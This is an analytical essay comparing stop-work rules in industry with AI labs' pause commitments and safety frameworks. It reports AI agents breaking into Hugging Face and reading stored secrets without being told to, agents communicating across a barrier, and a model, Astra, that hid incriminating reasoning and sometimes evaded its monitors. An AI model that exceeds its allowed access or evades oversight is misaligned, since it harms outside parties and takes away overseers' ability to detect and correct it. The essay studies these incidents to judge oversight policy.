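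NRC staff instead drafted a shutdown order based on a possible hazard. They had no guidance for deciding on such an order, so they borrowed five safety principles from the guidance on changing a license. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed to meet four of the five. In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

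FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, to name an operator who would start emergency cooling in an accident, and to shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days. One official told GAO the measures were "window dressing". NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would make a real difference, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

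The NRC's own risk estimate didn't support the delay. The agency put the chance of a tube failing and letting cooling water escape at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together, these put the risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 a year. That was more than five times the limit in the borrowed guidance, under which the agency would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials answered that the delay would last only seven weeks and put the added risk for that period at 1 in 200,000, which was still ten times the guideline for relaxing a license requirement.

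The true risk was higher than the NRC's estimate, which had left out corrosion. In March 2002, with the plant shut down, FirstEnergy found that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's six-inch-thick lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant didn't get permission to restart until March 2004.

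Besides the ban on leaks through the vessel, the license limited leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the hole was about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC had based the limit on what instruments could measure in 1973, so a plant could comply with it while acid corroded the vessel's lid.

CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that the NRC's inspector general concluded officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown. It also reported that FirstEnergy had warned of high costs and possible power shortages. The inspector general found that the NRC had considered the cost to the company. The NRC's chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not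 resolve the dispute over cost or judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had kept so few records of the decision.

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to get the delay. This only partly excuses the NRC, because its staff suspected leaks and had written the order. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for deciding when a plant should shut down, but the NRC disagreed.

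### Everyone could have stopped the Deepwater Horizon

Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean, had stop-work authority, meaning they could halt work they thought was unsafe. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well the rig was finishing in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting one of the largest oil spills in history.

The best chance to use it came that evening, during a test of the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. The crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was pushing in. If the seal was sound, the pressure should have stayed at zero once they released it. Instead, the pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the disaster, one of the crew attributed this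 to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. They repeated the test on a smaller pipe and saw no flow. They accepted that result although the drill pipe still showed 1,400, and the well blew out less than two hours later.

People in that discussion had the power to stop, and some had been uneasy about the readings. But once they agreed that the test had succeeded, they had no apparent reason to stop. The commission found that neither federal regulations nor industry standards explained how to run or interpret the test, and BP and Transocean had no standard procedure either. Without a written limit to cite, anyone who objected would therefore have had to persuade experienced colleagues that they were misreading the well. The rig cost BP around $1 million a day, and the well was weeks behind schedule.

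Fear may also have played some part. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46 percent said some colleagues were afraid of reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. But fear can't explain why the senior people running the test carried on, since they had less reason to be afraid.

US regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore in 2013. By then they had also begun to require the cement test on such wells, and companies now have to submit the criteria for passing it in advance. These criteria probably matter more than stop-work authority, because a worker can compare a pressure reading with a number instead of having to argue about what the reading means.

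### The cord that stops a Toyota line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a loose part or falls behind pulls a cord that runs along the line or, in some plants, presses a button that has replaced it. *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), a Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina, describes how the cord worked at the company's Kentucky plant. Each car spent about a minute at a workstation. When a worker pulled the cord, a light flashed, music played, and a team leader hurried over. If the two of them could fix the problem before the car reached the end of the station, the team leader pulled the cord again and the line kept moving. Otherwise, that section of the line stopped.

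Each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Pulling the cord was therefore mainly a way to get help, and it was so routine that nobody had to be brave to do it.

To stop work on the Deepwater Horizon, a worker had to believe that the well was dangerous, make the case for stopping, and interrupt everyone else's work. At the Kentucky plant, a worker only had to notice that something differed from the standard, and the line would stop unless the team leader made it safe to continue within a minute.

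Even Toyota made exceptions when a stop became expensive. In the spring of 1992, the Kentucky plant was receiving faulty seats, and replacements took too long to arrive. Managers let the cars go down the line with the bad seats, then parked them for repair. They reasoned that people already knew about the problem, that workers could finish the cars without the right seats, and that stopping would cost too much. Cars piled up in the lot, and with the line still moving, no one had an urgent reason to find the cause.

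Line workers can also pull the cord only for problems they can see. It did not prevent the accelerator pedal and floor mat defects that led Toyota to recall millions of cars in 2009 and 2010. Stopping for five minutes is safe in a factory but not always at a half-finished well.

### Outsiders who see the results

In many drug trials, patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo or another treatment. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also means the company could go on giving people a harmful drug without knowing. Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians. A separate statistician shows the committee each group's results at scheduled meetings, and the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The company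 makes the final decision, but regulators and the ethics boards that oversee the trial can ask it to explain why it ignored a safety warning.

On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib, a drug meant to prevent heart disease, would be one of the most important medicines of its generation. By then Pfizer had spent about $800 million on it. Two days later, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients reported that 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial and gave up the drug the same day.

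Under the trial's plan, the committee's threshold for deaths was a difference between the two groups that chance alone would produce in no more than 10 trials out of 1,000. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, the difference between two groups of equal size would typically vary by about the square root of all the deaths, which is √133, or 11.5. The actual difference was 31, or 2.7 times that. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, in about 7 trials out of 1,000, which met the threshold.

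Such thresholds have to account for repeated looks at the data. If a committee checks five times, and each time accepts a result that chance would produce in 5 percent of trials, it will be misled about a useless drug in about 14 percent of trials. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence early on, especially before stopping because a drug seems to work. They often accept weaker evidence of harm, because wrongly deciding that a drug is harmful has different consequences for patients than wrongly deciding that it works.

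Formal independence doesn't always ensure that a safety committee will stop a trial. In 1999, the committee monitoring a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 patients on the drug had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on an older painkiller, and let the trial continue. NPR later reported that the chair's wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. The committee also had a scientific reason to hesitate, because the older drug might have been protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

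### Forty-three minutes of failure

Companies that run online services often have one team that wants to release new features and another that wants to keep the service stable, since each release may break something. Google popularized a way to settle the argument in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The company first chooses a target for how often the service must work. Whatever failure the target permits is the *error budget*:

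error budget = (1 − target) × length of the period

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9 percent target leaves a budget of 0.1 percent of that, or 43.2 minutes. A total outage of 20 minutes leaves 23.2. If a tenth of requests then fail for an hour, that uses another 6 minutes and leaves 17.2. Another total outage of 20 minutes exceeds what is left, and releases freeze.

Nobody has to show that the next release would be dangerous. Both teams accepted the number when no particular launch was at stake. Developers also have a reason to test their work carefully, because they need the remaining minutes themselves.

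A sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. A team may keep working on new features in some cases, for example if a company-wide network failure caused the service to miss its target, or if another team caused the outage and has frozen its own releases. The chief technology officer settles disagreements.

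These exceptions are reasonable, since it makes little sense to stop one team for another's mistake, but they give a team that wants to launch a reason to argue about who caused an outage. A company can also loosen the target. Lowering it from 99.9 to 99.5 percent would raise the monthly budget to 216 minutes. The calculation covers only recent weeks, so old outages drop out of it and a freeze can end without anyone having fixed the cause.

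An error budget also measures only what its designers chose to count. Intruders who quietly read customers' email cause no downtime, so they use none of the budget. When Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys, it protected reliability but weakened security.

### The case against halting too readily

Los Alamos stopped work in 2004 over apparently missing disks that had never existed. The halt was an overreaction, since the laboratory had lost no secrets, but it did have employees covering up errors involving classified material. According to GAO, those responsible for the mistaken inventory entries later falsified records to hide the mistake.

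The two cost estimates, $121 million and $370 million, differ largely because they count different things. GAO illustrated this with an imaginary unit that pays its staff $10,000 a day and has resumed only the 40 percent of its work that is low-risk. The laboratory would count the remaining $6,000 as the daily cost of the halt. The federal agency would count the whole $10,000 until the unit's last activity resumed. The agency also counted administrative support for the halted work. Including that support would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155 million. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) gave a wider range, $127 million to $500 million, and attributed it to the laboratory.

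The stoppage at Los Alamos also disrupted other organizations. Sandia National Laboratories could not build 300 weapon components, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos couldn't supply a part. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without the training Los Alamos was due to give them. Still, nearly all the delayed programs had caught up by September 2005.

A narrower halt might have been enough to find the disks. The Energy Department's other sites only had to stop using removable classified media until they had counted and secured them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million. Those sites knew exactly what they had to do to restart. At Los Alamos, the director, G. Peter Nanos, was trying to change the behavior of the whole workforce, which is much harder to define or check.

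Safety staff and scientists disagreed about whether the halt was necessary. McAtee (2005), the laboratory's head of health and safety, wrote in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* that Nanos had little confidence that the laboratory had identified and dealt with its risks. Recorded safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year before the halt, which supported the concern. But in the same exchange, Holian (2005), a physicist there, pointed out that the injury rate in 2003 was 1.9 per 100 workers, lower than at the three other main weapons laboratories. Both can be right, since serious injuries are rare and close calls can increase without more people getting hurt.

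The effect on staff was bad. The laboratory fired four people and punished eight others, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004), and many scientists there thought Nanos had overreacted and insulted them. One engineer with 28 years of service retired at once because of a rumor about pensions, and Holian also decided to retire. The federal government cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by $5.1 million according to Physics Today, or $5.8 million according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

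The halt's effect on later reporting is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned* reported that union officials warned in July 2004 that Nanos's tough talk could discourage people from admitting mistakes. The officials also said many employees already kept quiet about missing drives for fear of retaliation. In June 2005, after work had fully resumed, an employee who had inhaled acid fumes took seven weeks to tell managers, even though he or she had gone to the hospital. The delay fits the warning, but one case can't show that the halt caused it, and staff had hidden mistakes before the halt. Employees also raised thousands of concerns during the halt, when managers were asking for them.

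Injury figures don't settle the question either. Holian reported that the injury rate was 2.0 for the first half of 2004 but 2.5 for the first nine months. If staff worked similar hours in each quarter, the rate for July to September was about (3 × 2.5) − (2 × 2.0), or 3.5. He blamed the increase on stress and a rush to meet artificial deadlines. But people may also have started reporting minor injuries that they would previously have ignored, which would be an improvement.

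Holian also wrote that Nanos had threatened to close the laboratory again over any future infraction. A rule like that could seriously discourage people from reporting mistakes, because admitting even a small one would put thousands of colleagues out of work. At Toyota, a worker who pulls the cord usually causes no trouble for anyone.

The halt also left out some of the work that most needed attention. In March 2005, three workers were exposed to plutonium while cleaning a tank, after a radiation technician let them remove contaminated respirators. House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) records a congressman's explanation that the technician had not been retrained because the laboratory had classed radiation protection as essential, which exempted it from the halt and the training that came with it. The laboratory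 still had safety problems in 2007, according to Claims Journal's *GAO* (2007).

A halt without a clear end can also last far longer than intended. In 2013, Los Alamos stopped some of its plutonium work, and managers expected the pause to be short. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* reported that parts of the building stayed shut for nearly four years.

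### What the rules that held have in common

These industries differ too much for a comparison to prove why some rules work, but it can suggest reasons. Rules seem to stop work more reliably when they depend on something people can check than when people must judge the danger. Reactor operators check whether a generator works, and a software team adds up minutes of failure, without having to show that disaster is likely. The Deepwater Horizon's crew and the NRC officials dealing with Davis-Besse had to judge how dangerous things were, and both groups found a reason to carry on.

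A clear trigger isn't enough, though. Airline crews have exact limits for a safe approach, but they usually still land when they are outside them. At a nuclear plant, the NRC has its own inspectors on site, and operators must report any shutdown that the license requires. Pfizer's monitoring committee did not stand to profit from selling the drug. In both cases, someone who would not lose money from stopping could see whether the conditions for it had been met.

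The rules that did stop work also set in advance how to weigh the cost of a halt against the loss it might prevent, so managers didn't have to work this out when stopping looked most expensive. Most of these stops were also limited. A reactor can restart when the generator works, and a Toyota line can restart when the team leader clears the fault. People accept such interruptions more easily than a closure with no visible end, and the interruptions give them practice at stopping.

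Exceptions did less harm when someone had to justify them before the deadline and attach conditions, as with the generator whose fuel tank needed cleaning. At Davis-Besse, the exception resulted from a negotiation that the NRC barely recorded. The plant's six-hour rule was as strict as any of these rules, but it applied only once someone had determined that there was a leak, and nobody had to look for one until the reactor shut down.

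## What have AI labs promised to stop for, and have the promises held?

AI labs have put most of their stopping rules in their safety frameworks. Each lab defines its own trigger for stopping, judges whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite the framework. A nuclear plant, by contrast, runs under a license from a regulator.

The labs also made a joint promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The frameworks were meant to turn these commitments into working rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three labs, found that all three had set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were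 insufficient, and that each could update its policy.

### What the clauses cover

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Who can amend it | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe while Anthropic leads the field | Development and release, for a time | Anthropic's leaders | Its board, after consulting a trust that appoints directors | Capability and position in the race |
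| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or self-improvement | Further development, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model nears a "critical capability level" and safeguards fall short | Possibly release or development | Internal safety councils | Google | Capability |
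| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development | Senior managers | Meta | Capability |
| xAI, August 2025 | Leaving a system running would make a catastrophe much more likely | That system, temporarily | xAI | xAI | Events, including loss of control |

Google's wording is the loosest. In 2024 it wrote that it would put further deployment or development of a dangerous model on hold, or add other protections. In February 2025 it weakened this to say that its response "may involve" a hold. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage under which bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Meta's wording is firmer, but it covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model may not count if people could mount the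 same attack with a rival's.

Most of these triggers concern what a model can do. Such triggers can prompt a lab to stop before anyone gets hurt, but a lab learns about a model's abilities mainly from its own tests, and a breach can reveal something the tests missed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to check reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working and to review the safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone to stop. The framework also covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by colluding with the software that monitors them. If such a model is already rated dangerous in another respect, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still hold. So when responders saw agents communicating across a barrier on June 27, 2026, the framework gave them no clear reason to halt the test.

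xAI's clause is the exception, since it covers a system that is already causing trouble. But someone first has to conclude that leaving the system on would make a catastrophe much more likely, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew had to make a similar judgment about their well.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter limits on use. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the level they would reach. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

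Later versions gradually loosened the promise. The October 2024 version kept Anthropic's duty to hold back training but allowed interim measures in place of the full safeguards. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, and it dropped a promise to define the next level, ASL-4, before training a model at ASL-3.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The new standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the change at the time. There was a case for the narrower standard, because few insiders can attempt such a theft and guarding against them is expensive. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic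 relaxed the requirement just before it would have applied.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The third version of its safety policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. According to Time, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

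Anthropic argued that a careful lab achieves little by pausing while others continue, because the least careful labs then set the pace and the careful one loses the money and advanced models it needs for safety research. It also said that it could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help, and that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

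The first point has some support. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in November would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. However, the argument works much better for some dangers than for others. One lab's pause may do little to keep somebody from building a catastrophic model, but a lab can prevent its own model from breaking into another company by stopping, whatever its rivals do. Hugging Face would have been safer in July if OpenAI alone had halted its tests.

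Critics also pointed out that Anthropic knew in 2023 that its rivals might not pause. Chris Painter of METR told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The danger from NASA's O-rings rose in roughly this way.

The broadest attack on Anthropic came on November 18, 2026, in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organizers also cited the February change. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were safety researchers and others wanted faster AI development, so they can't all have had the same objection. The statement shows that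 many people no longer trust Anthropic's description of itself, but the number of signatures doesn't settle whether it would do any good for one lab to pause alone.

Since dropping its promise in February, Anthropic has held back training twice, once over the summer and again from November. It is not known to have paused training while the promise was in force. A lab can evidently stop without having promised to, which complicates the criticism. But outsiders could not have predicted either pause from the policy, and Anthropic would have broken no public commitment by continuing to train.

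### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model rated High makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must safeguard it before release. A model rated Critical could open a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI must also safeguard it during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

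OpenAI classes a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

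The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for the group. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. The group weighs all the evidence, so no test score automatically triggers a halt. It is also supposed to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

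*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, called the framework's treatment of dangerous internal use a real improvement. But the post concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, several outside experts argued that its models had reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought a plain reading of the policy supported this. The models had worked for days without direction, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have adequate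 safeguards before going further.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the company didn't answer the same question from Platformer. OpenAI had some grounds to disagree. The Midas Project's founder acknowledged that the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels", since a complete demonstration might require taking over the core of an operating system. It's also debatable whether a package service or Hugging Face's servers counted as well defended. The incident seems to fit the second test better, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they worked out the route themselves.

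On July 25, the day the Fortune story appeared, OpenAI ended all work with the research model that had driven most of the attack, though it never publicly rated the model Critical. A Critical rating would have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI was already selling and continued to rate High.

The experts had made a related complaint in February. OpenAI's table of safeguards requires protections against a model's own misbehavior when the model is rated High for hacking ability and staff use it widely inside the company. The experts said OpenAI had skipped these protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The table mentions such independence in its description of the risk but not in its list of requirements,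 so OpenAI had already resolved one ambiguity in the framework in the way that required fewer safeguards.

### How Astra got through

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded about Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Paused Astra work that missed new security controls |
| August 18 | No final rating | Kept many Astra jobs on hold and said it was rewriting the framework |
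| August 28 | No final rating | Restarted its large reinforcement learning run |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | No change | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached the first conclusion the night before. OpenAI added monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and promised to involve government agencies in testing. Axios described this as slowing development, "as required" by the framework. But the framework uses the word "halt", and Astra work that met the new controls continued.

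OpenAI can defend this by arguing that the clause may not yet have applied, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached". It can also argue that, even if the clause did apply, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary safeguards, which it can do by writing them down. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, which would be a more demanding condition. But the 2025 text describes safeguards only for the High level, so people outside OpenAI had no Critical standard to compare the new controls with.

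OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, though it didn't promise to. On August 18 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios. It doesn't appear to have published a revision before it released Astra. The company had time to settle the rules for a Critical model before it had one to sell, but seems not to have done so.

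The slowdown did change how OpenAI used its computers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent in the week after August 7. Computing for other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

These figures imply that the restriction reduced total training by roughly 2 percent. If Astra-class models started with 100 units of computing, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85 percent of that, or 50.3. That gain was a 17.2 percent increase, so the other models must have started with about 293, and the total fell from 393 to 384. A lab can therefore obey a rule about a single model and still do almost as much training as before. This isn't evasion, because such a rule should move work from a dangerous model to less dangerous ones.

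On August 18, OpenAI left open when the large run would restart. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) later gave the date. The run was apparently for a future version of Astra. The same post announced both that Astra was Critical and that it was safe enough to release, so the public never saw OpenAI hold back a model it had declared Critical.

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also rebuilt the hardest ExploitGym tasks to include tempting targets outside the assigned work. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The released product would monitor Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious actions, and only selected users would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

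These are real improvements, and the test built from the July incident is a good one. But 8.5 percent of the requests still got through, and an attacker can try many times. Monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, also became weaker in Astra, the model that needed it most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text, and it stressed that these results came mainly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

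Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what one thinks it promised. It noticed the threshold, told the public within a day, delayed work at some loss to itself and added protections. The airlines' pilots usually do none of these things when they cross a limit. But the framework plainly required OpenAI to halt, and OpenAI decided for itself that a partial pause was enough, that the new safeguards met the standard, and that the model could go on sale 27 days after the first warning.

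### The 30-minute rule

Under the rule that OpenAI announced on August 18, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a "critical security boundary". If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools.

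This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet before the Challenger launch. Someone who wants to continue must show that nothing is wrong. On July 19, this requirement would have made responders pause the tests about five hours earlier than they did, if the alert had been rated severe enough. That might have kept agents from reading OpenAI's stored secrets.

The rule still leaves a lot to people's judgment:

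- OpenAI didn't list which boundaries are critical, and a less severe alert starts no clock.
- The teams decide what counts as conclusive, possibly at night and with researchers waiting for results.
- "The activity" could mean one run or every run that shares a service, a difference that would have mattered on June 27.
- OpenAI gave no restart condition, and didn't say who may approve a restart.
- The company described all this as its "current implementation", so it can change the rule whenever it likes.

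The time limit starts only after an alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of its system detecting the activity, so a model might have an hour in total. The rule also does nothing if a model gets past the monitor, as Astra sometimes could.

OpenAI has since reduced the role of human judgment. On September 28 it published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Under the guidelines, a team must write something like one before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, and senior reviewers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If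 a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause every related run.

These guidelines would have addressed much of what went wrong in early July, when tests resumed with no published evidence that anyone had questioned the repair. They still have gaps, because acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it and every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI. In September, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and writing a framework to formalize them.

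By November, OpenAI had a trigger that required almost no judgment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards on November 18, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarized them. Training takes place without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. In July, responders did not block new ExploitGym runs until the following day. The internet trigger is narrow, since agents can do damage inside a company's network without reaching the internet, but it is much closer to a reactor's broken generator than to a judgment about whether a model is Critical.

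### Why promises weaken when they fall due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defenses there, but if people build anyway, it will want to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build.

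A lab's promise to stop can fail in the same way. For the invented company that bears one fifth of a possible loss, a halt costs $50 million and saves an expected $20 million. Stopping leaves it $30 million worse off, although everyone together would gain. Suppose that promising to stop earns the company goodwill worth $10 million from recruits, customers and regulators, and that there is a 10 percent chance it will ever have to stop.

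| When | What the company gains | What it expects to lose | Its cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the promise | $10 million in goodwill | 10% of $30 million, or $3 million | Promise |
| The promise falls due | Nothing new | $30 million | Carry on, unless breaking the promise costs more than $30 million |

The company can be sincere when it makes the promise. Rewriting the promise later is even easier than breaking it. If a rewrite causes $5 million worth of bad publicity, the company still comes out $25 million ahead. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly change that.

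Capability thresholds make the problem worse, because a model dangerous enough to cross one is likely to be the lab's most valuable model. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had ever released widely. So a lab has the most to lose by stopping just when the rule applies. A trigger based on a breach has less of this problem, since a breach can happen with any model, including one the lab doesn't plan to sell.

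A lab can break or amend a promise without being time-inconsistent, because it may learn something that would have changed its mind from the start. A rule that nobody could correct would also be dangerous. Some of Anthropic's reasons fit this description, such as the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. But its main reason was the risk that rivals would keep going, which was not new. The May 2025 change is a stronger sign of time inconsistency, because Anthropic loosened the standard days before it had to meet it.

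OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI can also amend the framework without meeting them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments, and the chief executive or a delegate approves them.

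The newer promises are vaguer. In September OpenAI wrote that it would respond "appropriately", by stopping if necessary, whenever it found that proceeding posed an unacceptable risk. It set no threshold for that risk, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through government intervention and collective action by labs. Anthropic's February argument also supports collective action, since a lab loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too. But collective rules don't exist yet, and a lab can keep developing AI while it waits for them.

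It's uncertain how far the law could hold OpenAI to the promise it did make. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework, which contains the instruction to halt, as voluntary, although the EU requires the largest developers to have such a policy. OpenAI has written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees another way to hold OpenAI to it. The group argues that when OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments about exactly these decisions, including how quickly to resume testing after a partial repair, and that the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI must answer for them.

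## Which commitments would make an AI lab stop?

A lab could write a rule that would have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests on June 27, 2026, based only on what responders knew that day. That was two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would have to leave much less to judgment than the labs' current frameworks do. A lab can adopt most of it alone, but it has little reason to set serious penalties for breaking it, and it can't make its rivals stop.

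### What should trigger a halt

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that could create a new way to cause severe harm, but experts can argue for weeks about whether a model meets that description. Finding out whether a model accessed a network without permission is usually quicker, because there are logs to check.

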